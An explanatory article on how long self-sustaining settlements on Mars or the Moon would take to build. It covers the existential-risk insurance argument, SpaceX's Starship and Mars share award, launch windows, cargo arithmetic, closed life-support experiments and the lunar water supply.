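# Self-sustaining settlements off Earth: how long they would take, and what that means for reducing existential risk

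## What counts as a self-sustaining settlement, and why it is proposed as insurance

A self-sustaining settlement is a community beyond Earth that could keep its people alive, raise new generations and replace its equipment indefinitely with no imports from Earth. Nobody has built one. The only people now living off Earth are small crews on space stations, who eat food brought by rocket. Proposals for something larger usually concern Mars or the Moon, and their supporters give several reasons, including science, trade and the appeal of settling space for its own sake. Another reason is that an independent population could carry on the species if a catastrophe killed everyone on Earth. Supporters who stress this reason often call a settlement insurance, or a backup.

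### Existential risk and lesser catastrophes

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into use with a 2002 paper, and Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) is about such risks. A disaster can kill a large share of a population without meeting this definition. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but the population recovered within about two hundred years. A war or plague that killed 99 per cent of the people now alive would leave some 80 million survivors, and whether it was an existential catastrophe would depend on whether they ever rebuilt.

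This matters for settlement because, as long as tens of millions of people live on somewhere on Earth, the species survives with or without a city on Mars. The city might help the survivors, or flourish while they stagnate, but it would not be what prevented extinction. The philosopher Ian Stoner makes this point about asteroids in a passage that Gottlieb's *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* quotes in order to answer it. Stoner finds it easy to imagine an impact that sets civilisation back a few hundred years, but very hard to imagine one that kills everyone. The definition also includes disasters that don't cause extinction, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. In that case, a settlement would help only if the tyranny could not reach it.

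### From outpost to independence

An outpost is an off-Earth base, such as the International Space Station, whose crews rotate and whose supplies come from Earth. By November 2025 the station had been continuously occupied for 25 years, but it still relies on deliveries, so long occupation does not show independence. In a supplied settlement, people move in permanently and may make much of what they use, but they still need ships to bring some essentials. Turyshev (2026) makes the same distinction in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, writing that permanent habitation can include trade with Earth and that surviving a cut in essential imports is a further capability.

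| Stage | Who lives there | Where essentials come from | If the ships stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpost | Rotating adult crews | Earth, with some recycling on site | The crew goes home or dies when stores run out |
| Supplied settlement | Permanent residents, perhaps families | Partly local, partly Earth | People last as long as the scarcest essential item |
| Self-sustaining settlement | Successive generations | Local production | The population lives on |

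Turyshev divides the path more finely, into six stages that run from robotic preparation to "increasing independence". Each stage has a gate, a set of requirements that a settlement must meet before it moves on, and every later gate keeps the earlier requirements. Most of them concern things an outpost also needs, such as shelter, air and reserves for a missed delivery. The requirements for population regeneration and independence go further. For population regeneration, people must be able to bear and raise healthy children, care for dependants and replace expertise as older members die. For independence, they must be able to renew every indispensable class of product, and the machines that make those products, while imports are interrupted. A group of neighbouring settlements could meet these conditions together even if none met them alone.

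The last column of the table is the simplest way to tell the stages apart, and Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, judges his own plans by it. Inverse's *SpaceX Mars city* reports his 2020 "acid test", which is whether Mars would die out if ships from Earth stopped coming for any reason, from nuclear war to something banal. It is sensible to include banal causes, since a bankruptcy or a loss of political interest on Earth would cut off a settlement as surely as a war would. Kyiv.news (2025) transcribed a 2025 talk at Starbase, SpaceX's Texas launch site, in which Musk set a stricter test. Mars must be able to keep growing after the supply ships stop.

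The test needs a time span. Good launch opportunities from Earth to Mars come about every 26 months, so one missed opportunity leaves 52 months between arrivals. A settlement with full warehouses could get through that and still perish in its tenth year alone. The useful quantity is import-free endurance, meaning how long a settlement survives once shipments stop. For any one essential item, Turyshev calculates it as

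endurance = (usable stock − minimum safe stock) ÷ (losses + amounts that growth ties up − local production)

where everything in the second bracket is a rate per year. His reference settlement of 1,000 people eats about 226 tonnes of dry food a year. Suppose that it holds 112 tonnes in reserve and can safely eat all of it. With no farms the food lasts half a year. If farms supply half the diet it lasts a year, and if they supply nine-tenths it lasts about five. Once they supply everything, food no longer sets a limit at all, but something else may, because the settlement as a whole lasts only until the first indispensable item runs out. That item could be a medicine or an electronic controller, neither of which weighs much or looks important on a cargo list.

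High local output can hide this kind of dependence. In one of Turyshev's worked cases, a local plant replaces all 100 tonnes of a product that ships used to bring each year. Ships must still bring about 16 tonnes a year of process inputs and support for the plant. Without these deliveries, the plant would soon stop.

Machines fail more slowly than food runs out. Turyshev assumes 30 tonnes of equipment per resident, of which about 5 per cent wears out beyond repair each year. This share is called the retirement rate. If nobody made replacements, half the equipment would be gone in about fourteen years. A lack of children would take longer to end a settlement, but even with perfect machinery, its adults would die out within a lifetime. So a settlement could be in good health after a five-year interruption in supplies and still be on course to fail.

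Because no one would stop the supply ships for good just to test whether a settlement is self-sustaining, Turyshev proposes a series of trial interruptions. Residents would lengthen them only after restoring their reserves during a trial rather than drawing them down. Restored reserves are better evidence of independence than survival alone, but a trial of a few years could not show that children born in the settlement will grow up, have healthy children and keep the factories going.

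### The insurance argument

The argument for settlement as insurance has four premises.

1. All of humanity depends on one planet, so a single event that kills everyone there ends the species.
2. A second population that did not depend on Earth would live through at least some such events.
3. People can establish that population before such an event happens.
4. The reduction in risk is worth its cost, compared with what the same money and effort could do elsewhere.

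If all four hold, humanity should build the settlement. The astronomer Carl Sagan made a case of this kind in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), arguing that because asteroid and comet impacts are certain, any civilisation that lasts must eventually leave its home planet. The physicist Stephen Hawking repeated the argument in lectures and interviews from the 2000s on, and his reasons included nuclear war and engineered viruses. Musk has done the most to connect the argument to an actual programme. TRT World's *Mission impossible* describes an interview in which he called going to Mars a form of "life insurance" for humanity.

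The comparison with insurance is loose. Ordinary insurance pays the people who suffer the loss, or their families, whereas a settlement on Mars would protect the species from extinction. It would do nothing for the billions who died on Earth, and it need not have room to evacuate any of them. Its value therefore lies mostly in the people who would live afterwards, and someone who gives little weight to future generations will think it poor value for money however well the engineering goes.

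The first premise is close to a plain fact. Earth is a single point of failure for humanity, the engineering term for a part whose failure brings down the whole system. The second premise needs more care because "independent" has two meanings. A settlement must be able to live without Earth's goods, which the ships-stop test measures, and it must also escape whatever killed the people on Earth. Conditional survival, the probability that a settlement lives on given that everyone on Earth has died, combines both. A settlement that made all its own food and machines could still have low conditional survival if one cause, or a linked set of causes, reached both it and Earth. Turyshev's examples of this correlated failure include shared pathogens, shared software and a war that spreads.

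Stoner thinks a Mars settlement would protect against few dangers. He argues that a nearby supernova would threaten both planets and that people would carry war and environmental destruction with them. Gottlieb agrees that a settlement would not protect against everything, but he does not think this is decisive, since a nuclear war on Earth need not spread to Mars and distance gives some protection against a pandemic. He is surely right that war could break out on Mars without coinciding with war on Earth. But his reply assumes that the settlement is self-sustaining, which is part of his definition of a colony. A settlement that depended on supplies from Earth could die out because of a war there, even if Mars stayed at peace.

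Gottlieb also suggests that even if Mars proves a poor refuge, it could serve as a way-station to a better one, for example by supplying rocket fuel made from its ice. He warns against relying on this too heavily, because more distant targets are harder to settle. This route would also take longer to make anyone safe.

### SpaceX's prospectus and the share award

SpaceX made the insurance argument to investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its first public sale of shares. The company says that life on one planet exposes humanity to threats it can neither predict nor control, and that moving beyond Earth would ensure "species-level redundancy". These claims are the first two premises of the argument. Redundancy here has its engineering sense of a spare that takes over when the first part fails. The prospectus contains no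 estimate of how likely such threats are and no comparison with other ways of meeting them.

On 13 January 2026 SpaceX's board granted Musk one billion restricted shares (200 million before a five-for-one share split). They vest, or become his to keep, in 15 nearly equal portions as the company's market value rises from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion in steps of $500 billion. No portion vests until SpaceX has also established a Mars colony of at least one million people, and Musk must still be working for the company when the board certifies the result. He has been able to vote the shares since the day of the grant. The full award was worth about $165 billion at the share price of 22 June 2026, according to *Elon Musk will get a billion shares of SpaceX* (Gioino, 2026), which notes that the company gave no date for the colony.

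The "Mars Colony Milestone" in SpaceX's *Class B Restricted Stock Award Agreement* (2026) requires the company to have founded "a permanent human colony on Mars" with a million or more residents. The contract sets no conditions on food, births, local industry or survival without shipments, and it doesn't define "permanent". A city of a million people that needed cargo from Earth at every launch opportunity would meet the wording. The board has the final say on interpretation and could read "permanent" more strictly, but the contract doesn't oblige it to. The award therefore doesn't require the self-sustaining settlement that the insurance argument depends on.

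The figure of one million probably comes from Musk's earlier thinking. Fortune (2017) reported a paper in which he wrote that a self-sustaining city on Mars would need at least a million people. The contract uses this minimum requirement as a proxy for independence. It is a weak proxy, because a city can have millions of people and still depend on outside supplies. Any large city on Earth would go hungry within weeks if lorries stopped delivering food.

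The gap also has a commercial side. SpaceX lists carrying passengers and cargo to the Moon and Mars among its possible future markets, and it expects that a sustained human presence there would require regular transport of people, equipment and materials. A transport company earns money from a settlement that keeps ordering supplies. Turyshev points out that, whatever anyone's motives, cheaper shipping makes life off Earth easier but also weakens the financial case for making things locally. The rockets that make a settlement possible could therefore keep it dependent on supplies from Earth for a long time, unless someone pays for independence for its own sake.

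Mars may not come first. Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon* reports that Musk now puts a "self-growing city" on the Moon ahead of a Mars colony, and the prospectus describes a lunar presence as a stepping stone to Mars. The share award's million-person condition has no lunar equivalent.

### Lead time and alternatives

Whether people can build a settlement in time depends on its lead time, the number of years from now until it is self-sustaining. The lead time does not end with the first landing, or even with a million residents, if the settlement still depends on Earth. Until the settlement can survive without Earth, it offers no protection against a catastrophe that kills everyone on Earth, so such a catastrophe would do as much damage the year before completion as it would tomorrow.

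How much this matters depends on the danger. TRT World reports that Musk's "life insurance" remark was based on the Sun eventually making Earth uninhabitable. That is hundreds of millions of years away, so a settlement that took a thousand years would be soon enough. In the 2020 interview he asked instead whether a self-sustaining city would come before or after a third world war, thought it unlikely to come after, and conceded that it would probably not come in his lifetime. Against a danger that could arrive this soon, a settlement's value depends almost entirely on how long it takes to build. Gottlieb imagines an asteroid that astronomers discover ten years before impact, with Mars as a home for people already alive. Turyshev replies to all such cases that a few years of warning is too short for construction that takes several decades, so the independent settlement has to exist before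 the warning comes. How long that takes depends on whichever of transport, life support, healthy births and local industry is slowest to develop.

The cost premise depends on the alternatives. Stoner suggests asteroid detection and deflection, seed banks and better ways of preserving knowledge. Others propose a refuge on Earth, prepared so that some people survive a catastrophe that kills most others. Science History Institute's *The Folly of the Martian Back Up Plan* argues that Earth would be easier to live on than Mars even after a total nuclear war. Gottlieb answers that each measure on Earth covers a narrow range of threats, and that bunkers might need provisions for thousands of years to match what a settlement offers. But he argues only that improving the odds of human survival would make it permissible to settle Mars despite the damage to a site of scientific interest, and he leaves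 open whether anyone has a duty to do it. Showing that settlement should take priority would require a further argument. If a measure on Earth reduced the same risk by as much and cost less, the insurance argument would favour that measure.

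## Getting people and cargo to the Moon and Mars

A ship carrying machinery to Mars has to reach Earth orbit, refuel there, fly to Mars, land and be unloaded. By late 2026 SpaceX had reached orbit with the rocket it intends to use for Mars, but nobody had refuelled a spacecraft in orbit on anything close to the scale needed.

### Launch and refuelling

SpaceX's Starship rocket has two stages. A booster called Super Heavy powers the first few minutes of flight and then falls back to Earth, while the upper stage, the ship, carries crew or cargo on to orbit. SpaceX wants to reuse both stages because a settlement needs thousands of flights, and throwing away a rocket each time would cost far too much. To recover a stage, SpaceX steers it back to the launch tower, where two mechanical arms catch it. According to company figures cited in *Starship Flight 15* (David, 2026), SpaceX had caught three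 boosters of an older version before that flight and flown two of them again.

Starship flew four times between May and November 2026. PBS's *SpaceX launches its biggest Starship mega rocket yet on test flight* (2026) describes the first flight, which introduced a larger, redesigned version. The July flight went mostly to plan, though the booster hit the sea hard, according to Spaceflight Now's *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight* (2026). On 28 September Starship reached orbit for the first time and released 26 satellites, but SpaceX cut the flight short because an engine had shut down early during the climb, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026). Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026) reports that the next ship launched on 13 November and spent about 22 hours in space before becoming the first ship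 caught by the tower. Its booster missed its catch and came down in the Gulf of Mexico, so SpaceX had still not recovered both stages from one launch.

A ship uses most of its propellant reaching orbit, so it must refuel before going further. According to SpaceNews, SpaceX plans to refuel its lunar lander by launching a depot into orbit, filling it from a series of tanker ships, and then docking the lander with it. Spacecraft have passed ordinary propellants to one another since 1978, but Starship burns methane and oxygen so cold that they boil away as they warm. Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026) reports that Starship has moved several tonnes of oxygen between its own tanks, but that after the July flight SpaceX had not yet tried moving propellant from one ship to another. Neither of the two later flights involved a second ship.

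Nobody knows how many tanker flights a trip will take. Estimates for a single Moon landing range from at least 15 launches (*At Least 15 Starship Launches Needed to Execute Artemis III Lunar Landing*, 2023) to 22 refuellings (Werner, 2026, *SpaceX Starship Will Need To Re-Fuel 22 Times In Space*). *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need* (Dinner, 2026) treats the number as unknown and adds that the tankers will have to work in two separate orbits. The estimates differ so much because they depend on how much propellant each tanker delivers. A ship's tanks hold roughly 1,500 tonnes, so filling them would take ten flights at 150 tonnes each but 22 at 70 tonnes each, plus more to replace propellant that boils off.

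Tankers also need to launch in quick succession, because propellant boils off while it waits. SpaceX aimed to launch one about every six days, according to a March 2026 audit of the lunar landers that Turyshev cites. The Starship flights of 2026 were about two months apart, and at that pace ten tanker flights would take a year and a half.

### Why ships leave for Mars every 26 months

The route to Mars that takes the least propellant is half an ellipse around the Sun, from Earth's orbit to Mars's orbit on the far side. Turyshev puts the voyage at 259 days. Mars takes 687 days to circle the Sun, so it covers about 136 degrees during the voyage while the ship covers 180. Mars must therefore be about 44 degrees ahead of Earth when the ship leaves. Earth gains about 0.46 degrees a day on Mars, so this alignment recurs every 780 days, or 26 months. Ships can leave some weeks early or late, and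 those that burn more propellant can make the crossing in about 180 days. But halfway between two alignments, the trip would take far more propellant than Starship could carry.

A crash or a grounded rocket would double the gap between deliveries to Mars from 26 months to 52. Without farms, the 1,000 people in Turyshev's reference settlement would need to store about 490 tonnes of dry food to last until the next delivery, or about 980 tonnes to last through a missed one.

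The same calendar slows development. Turyshev calculates how soon a crew could follow the first robotic cargo ship if engineers had to test the equipment on Mars before anyone left Earth. With half a year of tests, the crew would arrive 2.9 years after the cargo ship's launch. With one Martian year of tests, they would miss a launch opportunity and arrive five years after it. In December 2026 Musk hoped to land an uncrewed Starship on Mars within five or six years, according to Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026). The next good launch opportunities fall around the turn of 2029, in early 2031 and in spring 2033, so SpaceX has two chances to meet that goal. If it missed both, the first landing could not come before late 2033.

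The Moon is about three days away, and ships can leave for it on several days in most months. A missed delivery therefore means a delay of weeks, and engineers could fix a fault and try again many times between Mars launch windows.

### Landing, unloading and coming back

A ship arrives at Mars at about 5.6 kilometres per second. The atmosphere is thick enough to heat it intensely but too thin to stop a heavy vehicle. A vehicle's ballistic coefficient is its mass divided by its drag area, and the higher it is, the less the air slows the vehicle. As a vehicle of a given shape grows, its mass rises faster than its area. Turyshev finds that a vehicle 20 times as heavy has a ballistic coefficient 2.7 times as high. To have the same coefficient, the heavier vehicle would have to be about 4.5 times as wide as the lighter one.

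The heaviest loads landed on Mars so far, NASA's robotic rovers, weigh about a tonne. Studies of crewed missions consider landing about 20 tonnes, and SpaceX wants Starship to land 100. A ship that heavy would have to fire its engines into the oncoming air while still travelling faster than sound. SpaceX's smaller Falcon 9 boosters do this in the thin air high above Earth, which is encouraging, though they are slower and lighter than a ship arriving at Mars. SpaceX's experience of catching returning boosters with a launch tower helps less, because the first ships to reach Mars would have no tower and would have to stand on unprepared ground.

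Even with a good landing record, a settlement may not receive every item it needs to survive. Turyshev calculates that if 20 essential items travel on separate ships, each with a 99 per cent chance of arriving, the chance that all of them arrive is only 82 per cent. Planners can reduce this risk by sending two of each critical item, but that requires more cargo.

The Moon has no atmosphere, so ships landing there don't need to survive re-entry heating, but their engines must do all the braking. A ship going from low Earth orbit to the lunar surface has to change its speed by about 6 kilometres per second. Leaving the same orbit on a slow voyage to Mars takes a change of 3.6 kilometres per second, and the Martian atmosphere does most of the braking on arrival. A ship can therefore need more propellant to land on the Moon than on Mars, although Mars is hundreds of times further away.

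Once cargo lands, people or robots must unload it. Turyshev describes a study of 15 astronauts whose balance, mobility and two-handed coordination had all worsened after about six months on the International Space Station. Their mobility took around 30 days to approach its earlier level. People landing on Mars could be in a similar state, with no ground crew to help them, so he argues that their survival should not depend on their strength on arrival. Robots would have to unload the first cargo and get shelter, power and air working before people arrive.

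SpaceX plans to make methane and oxygen on Mars for the return trip, using the planet's ice and carbon dioxide atmosphere. In a 2024 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Volker Maiwald of the German Aerospace Center and colleagues checked the company's published mission plan. They estimated the mass of everything on board, calculated trajectories and found that the ship would be too heavy to get home, even if the crew recycled all their air and water. They also found no adequate power source for use on the surface. SpaceX has since introduced a larger and more powerful Starship, so the paper's mass estimates are out of date, but the gap in surface equipment remains. The only oxygen anyone has made on Mars is 122 grams, from a small experiment on NASA's Perseverance rover, and a returning ship needs hundreds of tonnes.

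Turyshev's benchmark round trip takes 860 days, with two 180-day crossings and 500 days on Mars. A ship on this schedule would miss the next launch opportunity by about 80 days and have to wait for the one after, so an operator would need about 2,000 ships to send 1,000 at every opportunity.

### The lunar programmes

The next crewed landings will be on the Moon, but they will be far smaller than a settlement needs. NASA has turned Artemis III into a 2027 test in low Earth orbit, where astronauts in its Orion capsule will practise docking with test versions of one or both of the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are building. Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test* (2026) reports that officials consider a mid-2027 launch on track, although *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight* (Wall, 2026) notes that the agency has not set a firm date. NASA plans to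 land Artemis IV near the lunar South Pole in 2028 and wants at least one landing a year after that. Two of the four astronauts on such a mission go down to the surface, according to Scientific American. One landing a year would support only a small outpost.

Both American landers depend on refuelling in orbit, but China's plan does not. jatan.space's *moon monday issue 276* describes an Apollo-like approach with only two launches per mission. China aims to land its first astronauts before 2030. Avoiding refuelling removes the least tested step, but a lander that fits on one rocket cannot bring much cargo.

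Musk expects a Starship to land on the Moon in late 2028. He also expects to carry up to "tens of thousands" of people to a lunar base within ten years, according to *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna* (Folk, 2026). He conceded that this was an outrageous number, given that only about a dozen people have ever been to the Moon. To carry even 10,000 people in ten years, 100 at a time, SpaceX would have to land ten passenger ships a year, each needing its own series of tanker flights, plus any cargo flights.

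### Transport for a city of a million

In *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species* (2017), Musk calculated that taking a million people to Mars, at 100 passengers per ship, would require 10,000 flights. If 1,000 ships left at every launch opportunity, this would take ten opportunities, with the last ship leaving about 20 years after the first. Allowing for a gradual build-up of the fleet, he expected it to take 20 to 50 opportunities.

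The figure of 100 passengers is optimistic. Turyshev assumes that each traveller needs 25 to 100 cubic metres, and SpaceX's published designs give a ship about 1,000 cubic metres of payload space. Even at the bottom of his range, 40 people would fill the ship, and the city would need 25,000 passenger flights. Without recycling, each person would also need about 980 kilograms of food, water and oxygen for a 180-day crossing, so supplies for 100 people would take up nearly all of a 100-tonne payload. If the ship recycled 98 per cent of its oxygen and water, the supplies would weigh only 13 tonnes, most of it food.

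Cargo matters much more than passengers. In 2019 Musk wrote that a million tonnes would hopefully be enough to make a Mars city sustainable, which is one tonne per settler for a city of a million people. The table uses his figures of 100 passengers per ship and 1,000 departures per launch opportunity, with an assumed 100 tonnes on each cargo ship, and varies only the cargo per settler.

| Cargo per settler | Cargo flights | All flights, with passengers | Launch opportunities | Years from first departure to last |
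|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20 | 41 |
| 10 tonnes | 100,000 | 110,000 | 110 | 236 |
| 100 tonnes | 1,000,000 | 1,010,000 | 1,010 | about 2,190 |

To finish any of these within ten opportunities, the fleet would instead have to grow to 2,000, 11,000 or 101,000 departures each time, not counting tanker flights. If a ship bound for Mars needed only five tanker flights, fewer than the estimates for a lunar landing, 1,000 departures would take 6,000 launches every 26 months, or nearly eight a day.

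One tonne seems unlikely to be enough without a great deal of local manufacturing. At the 30 tonnes of equipment per resident that Turyshev assumes, a city of a million would need 30 million tonnes, which would take the table's fleet about 310 opportunities, or 670 years, to deliver. If settlers made nine-tenths of it on Mars, the ships would bring three tonnes per resident and shipping would take 40 opportunities, or about 85 years. Making things on Mars would therefore shorten the schedule more than any likely improvement in the ships. It would also reduce shipping costs. At a hypothetical $100 per kilogram delivered, far below today's prices, shipping all 30 million tonnes would cost $3 trillion.

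These sums leave out the replacement of worn equipment, which makes up more than two-thirds of the cargo in Turyshev's case of a city that imports everything and grows to a million people over a century. In the last year of that century, the city receives 100 passenger flights and 18,100 cargo flights. The sums also assume that each cargo ship lands 100 tonnes. If each landed 20 tonnes, every figure for cargo flights would be five times as high.

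### Capacity to receive people

A ship that lands 100 people adds 100 residents only if homes, air, power, food and medical care are ready for them. Turyshev calls this receiving capacity and argues that it limits a settlement's growth more than the number of seats on ships does. For radiation shielding alone, he would cover residents' living and working space with about 157 tonnes of Martian soil per person. For one ship of 100 passengers, that is 15,700 tonnes, and machines moving 100 tonnes a day would need more than five months to place it.

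Landed cargo doesn't count as capacity until someone has installed it and shown that it works. Passengers cannot turn back if a power plant on Mars fails during the trip, so Turyshev would have the essential systems working before they leave. Equipment sent by the slow route takes eight and a half months to arrive, which leaves about 17 months to install and test it before the next passengers depart. If that work overruns, the passengers have to wait another 26 months.

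## Air, water, food and power without resupply

Once supply ships stop coming, people in a settlement have only what they have stored, what they can recycle, and what they can extract from the ground and air around them. How long they survive depends on how much oxygen, water, nitrogen and other essential substances these sources provide.

### Stocks and deficits

Turyshev writes the sum for one substance as a material balance:

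change in stock = local production + imports − losses − amounts that growth ties up

Recycling reduces losses, so it doesn't count as production. If residents use a quantity *q* of water each year and recycle a fraction *c* of it, called the recovery fraction, they lose *q* × (1 − *c*) a year. Population growth also ties up material, because each new resident needs a share of the air in the rooms, the water in the pipes and the reserves. If production doesn't cover losses and growth after imports stop, the settlement has to draw the deficit from its stock. Its import-free endurance is the spare stock divided by the annual deficit.

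In Turyshev's reference settlement, 1,000 residents each use 4 kilograms of water a day, or 1,460 tonnes a year in total, not counting water for crops. At 98 per cent recovery they lose about 29 tonnes a year, so a reserve of 290 tonnes would last ten years without resupply. Either doubling the reserve or raising recovery to 99 per cent would extend this to twenty years. To last indefinitely, the settlement needs a local source that yields as much water as it loses. The reserve then only has to cover breakdowns.

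Breakdowns can create a permanent deficit. If a settlement's recycling plant fails for ten days out of every 35, each failure leaves 40 tonnes of untreated wastewater. A plant with a quarter more capacity than it normally needs can clear one tonne of that backlog a day, or 25 tonnes before the next failure. The other 15 tonnes carry over, so the backlog grows with every cycle until it overflows any tank. Turyshev calculates that the plant would need at least 1.4 times the capacity it normally needs to keep up.

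Carbon dioxide would become a problem sooner than a lack of oxygen. If carbon dioxide removal stopped in a sealed habitat of 100,000 cubic metres, 1,000 people would raise the concentration to about ten times that of fresh air within 16 hours. They would take nearly five days to use up a seventh of the oxygen. A settlement therefore needs backup carbon dioxide removal equipment more urgently than extra oxygen tanks.

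### Experiments with closed habitats

In September 1991 eight people shut themselves into Biosphere 2, a 1.27-hectare complex of glasshouses in Arizona with its own farm, rainforest and miniature ocean. They stayed for two years and grew roughly four-fifths of their food. Over the first 16 months, oxygen fell from 20.9 per cent of the air to about 14.5 per cent, the equivalent of being at an altitude of 4,000 metres. In January 1993 the managers pumped more oxygen in.

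Scientists traced Biosphere 2's oxygen loss to its soil, which the builders had filled with organic matter. Microbes feeding on that matter used up oxygen faster than the plants released it. The microbes also gave off carbon dioxide, which the plants could have turned back into oxygen, but much of it reacted with the building's bare concrete and stayed there. The designers had left this large loss out of their material balance and found it only by running the system for more than a year. Biosphere 2 did not test life without outside energy, since it drew on a gas-fired power plant as well as Arizona sunlight.

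Soviet researchers had earlier tried a smaller and more mechanical approach in BIOS-3, a 315-cubic-metre steel chamber under Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Crews of three lived there for up to 180 days, breathing air that algae and wheat refreshed under electric lamps. The system recycled nearly all the air and most of the water, but the nutrient cycle stayed open because the crew ate dried meat from outside and stored most of their solid waste instead of returning it to the crops.

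The best result so far comes from Lunar Palace 1, a sealed laboratory in Beijing where two groups of four volunteers took turns living for 370 days in 2017 and 2018. Turyshev reports that the system recycled 98.2 per cent of its materials by mass, including all the oxygen and water that people used. That figure does not cover the city electricity or the factory-made lamps, pumps and filters that the crews depended on. A test with four people at a time for about a year also gives little evidence about slow problems, such as crop disease or trace chemicals that build up in the water. Turyshev notes that with perfect recovery, a contaminant keeps accumulating unless someone removes it.

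The International Space Station is the only one of these systems that has had to work in space. It recovers about 98 per cent of the water it collects from urine, sweat and breath, but its crews grow almost none of their food. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) lists food, filters, clothing, medical items and spares among the supplies that still have to come up by rocket. A crew of four needs about 2.7 tonnes of food a year. The water-recovery equipment also uses a great deal of energy, and according to Eos' *A Road Map to Truly Sustainable Water Systems in Space* it may not be efficient enough for longer missions.

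The only relevant trial on Mars is MOXIE, the oxygen experiment on NASA's Perseverance rover. It ran 16 times between 2021 and 2023, using electricity to split carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, and at its best made about 12 grams of oxygen an hour. Its total output would keep one person breathing for three and a half hours. MOXIE showed that the chemistry works in Martian air in different seasons and at different times of day. It did not run continuously for months, or liquefy or store the oxygen it made.

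The most recent work adds little on how to recycle air, water and nutrients in a closed loop. In October 2025 four volunteers began a planned 378-day stay in a mock Mars habitat at NASA's space centre in Houston, mainly so that researchers could study their health and performance. NASA is also working on a wastewater treatment facility that would recover water and nutrients for crops. Nobody has yet combined full recycling, a diet grown entirely on site and local power for even a hundred people.

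### The Mars One assessment

Mars One, a Dutch venture that went bankrupt in 2019, planned to send four people on a one-way trip to Mars every 26 months using existing technology. Sydney Do and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulated its life support in a 2014 conference paper and a 2016 article in *Acta Astronautica*, and found that the plan would not work.

Another problem was that the crops would produce too much oxygen. A plant releases oxygen as it grows all its parts, including stalks, leaves and roots, but people use only enough to metabolize the part they eat. A farm big enough to feed the crew therefore makes more oxygen than the crew uses, unless someone burns or composts the waste. In the 2014 simulation, oxygen approached the level at which fire becomes a serious danger, and the habitat vented air to lower it. Venting also released nitrogen, and when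 the nitrogen tanks ran out, the air pressure dropped until the simulated crew suffocated, about 68 days into the mission.

Engineers could in principle remove the excess oxygen, since factories on Earth already separate oxygen from air. But nobody had built such equipment for a spacecraft, and Mars One's plan did not include it. When Do's team tried to balance the atmosphere by other means, they needed either an enormous plant for processing Martian air or a substantially different design.

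Spare parts were a harder problem because the need for them grew with the settlement. Each new crew brought more pumps, fans and filters, while the old ones kept breaking. In the 2014 study, spares made up 62 per cent of the mass arriving from Earth after 130 months. The 2016 article found that by the fifth crew, launching only part of the necessary equipment and spares would cost about half of NASA's annual budget, and the cost was still rising. Rockets have become cheaper since then, which would lower the cost but not the mass of spares needed. Settlers can stop importing them only by making the parts themselves.

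### How long the Moon's water would last

The Moon's water lies mainly as ice in craters near the poles that have had no sunlight for about four billion years. Martin Elvis and Jonathan McDowell (2026), in *No cities on the Moon*, calculated how long it would support a city. Their sum is the endurance formula with no local production except the ice itself:

lifetime = reserve ÷ (population × use per person × fraction lost)

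*Don't Get Your Hopes Up for a City on the Moon* (Gough, 2026) quotes researchers who assumed a lunar ice reserve of a billion tonnes, which they call "a generous baseline". Their estimate of use per person covers drinking, washing, breathing, crops and rocket fuel. Without recycling, a million people would use up the ice in about 2.4 years, according to *Scientists Calculated How Long a Moon City Could Survive* (Prada, 2026). That implies about 417 tonnes per person per year, or 1.1 tonnes a day. This is far more than the 4 kilograms of personal water in Turyshev's settlement, but his crops also take up and release about 225 kilograms a day for each resident.

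At the Space Station's 98 per cent recovery, each person would lose only 8.3 tonnes of water a year. A million people would then empty the reserve in about 120 years, which Elvis and McDowell round to a century. The table applies the same loss per person to smaller populations and to a smaller reserve of about 33 million tonnes. *Moon Cities Could Face a Surprisingly Serious Water Problem* (Elvis, 2026) gives that figure for current estimates. The last column assumes that residents cut their losses to a tenth.

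| Population | 1 billion tonnes, 98% recovery | 33 million tonnes, 98% recovery | 33 million tonnes, 99.8% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 120,000 years | 4,000 years | 40,000 years |
| 10,000 | 12,000 years | 400 years | 4,000 years |
| 100,000 | 1,200 years | 40 years | 400 years |
| 1,000,000 | 120 years | 4 years | 40 years |

The size of the ice reserve is the least certain input. *Sverdrup-Henson crater* cites an estimate of 2.9 billion tonnes for the lunar south pole alone. *Distribution of water phase near the poles of the Moon* infers from small irregularities in the Moon's gravity that up to 3,000 cubic kilometres of water, or about three trillion tonnes, may fill underground pores. That would last a million people for hundreds of thousands of years. However, gravity readings are indirect evidence, and nobody has drilled to check. The estimates also don't cover how much of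 the ice miners could extract. Robotic missions from the United States and China may start to search for ice near the south pole as early as 2027, according to ABC News' *Forget lunar metropolises* (2026).

A lunar city might also lose less than 2 per cent of its water. The Station's engineers designed a small machine for a small crew, and a city could use heavier equipment. Water left in waste brine is still on the Moon, where residents could dry it out later. The permanent losses are the vapour and gas that leak into space and the water that rockets burn. Ellery (2020), in *Sustainable in-situ resource utilization on the moon*, argues that mining lunar water is unnecessary because life support can recycle so efficiently, and he compares burning it as propellant to burning fossil fuels. This suggests that a city could easily save water by fuelling rockets with something else.

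Elvis and McDowell accept that a roughly tenfold improvement in recycling would change their conclusion. Lunar Palace 1 recovered all the water its crews used, which suggests that such an improvement is possible for a handful of people. A city would have to do the same across its farms, laundries and factories for centuries.

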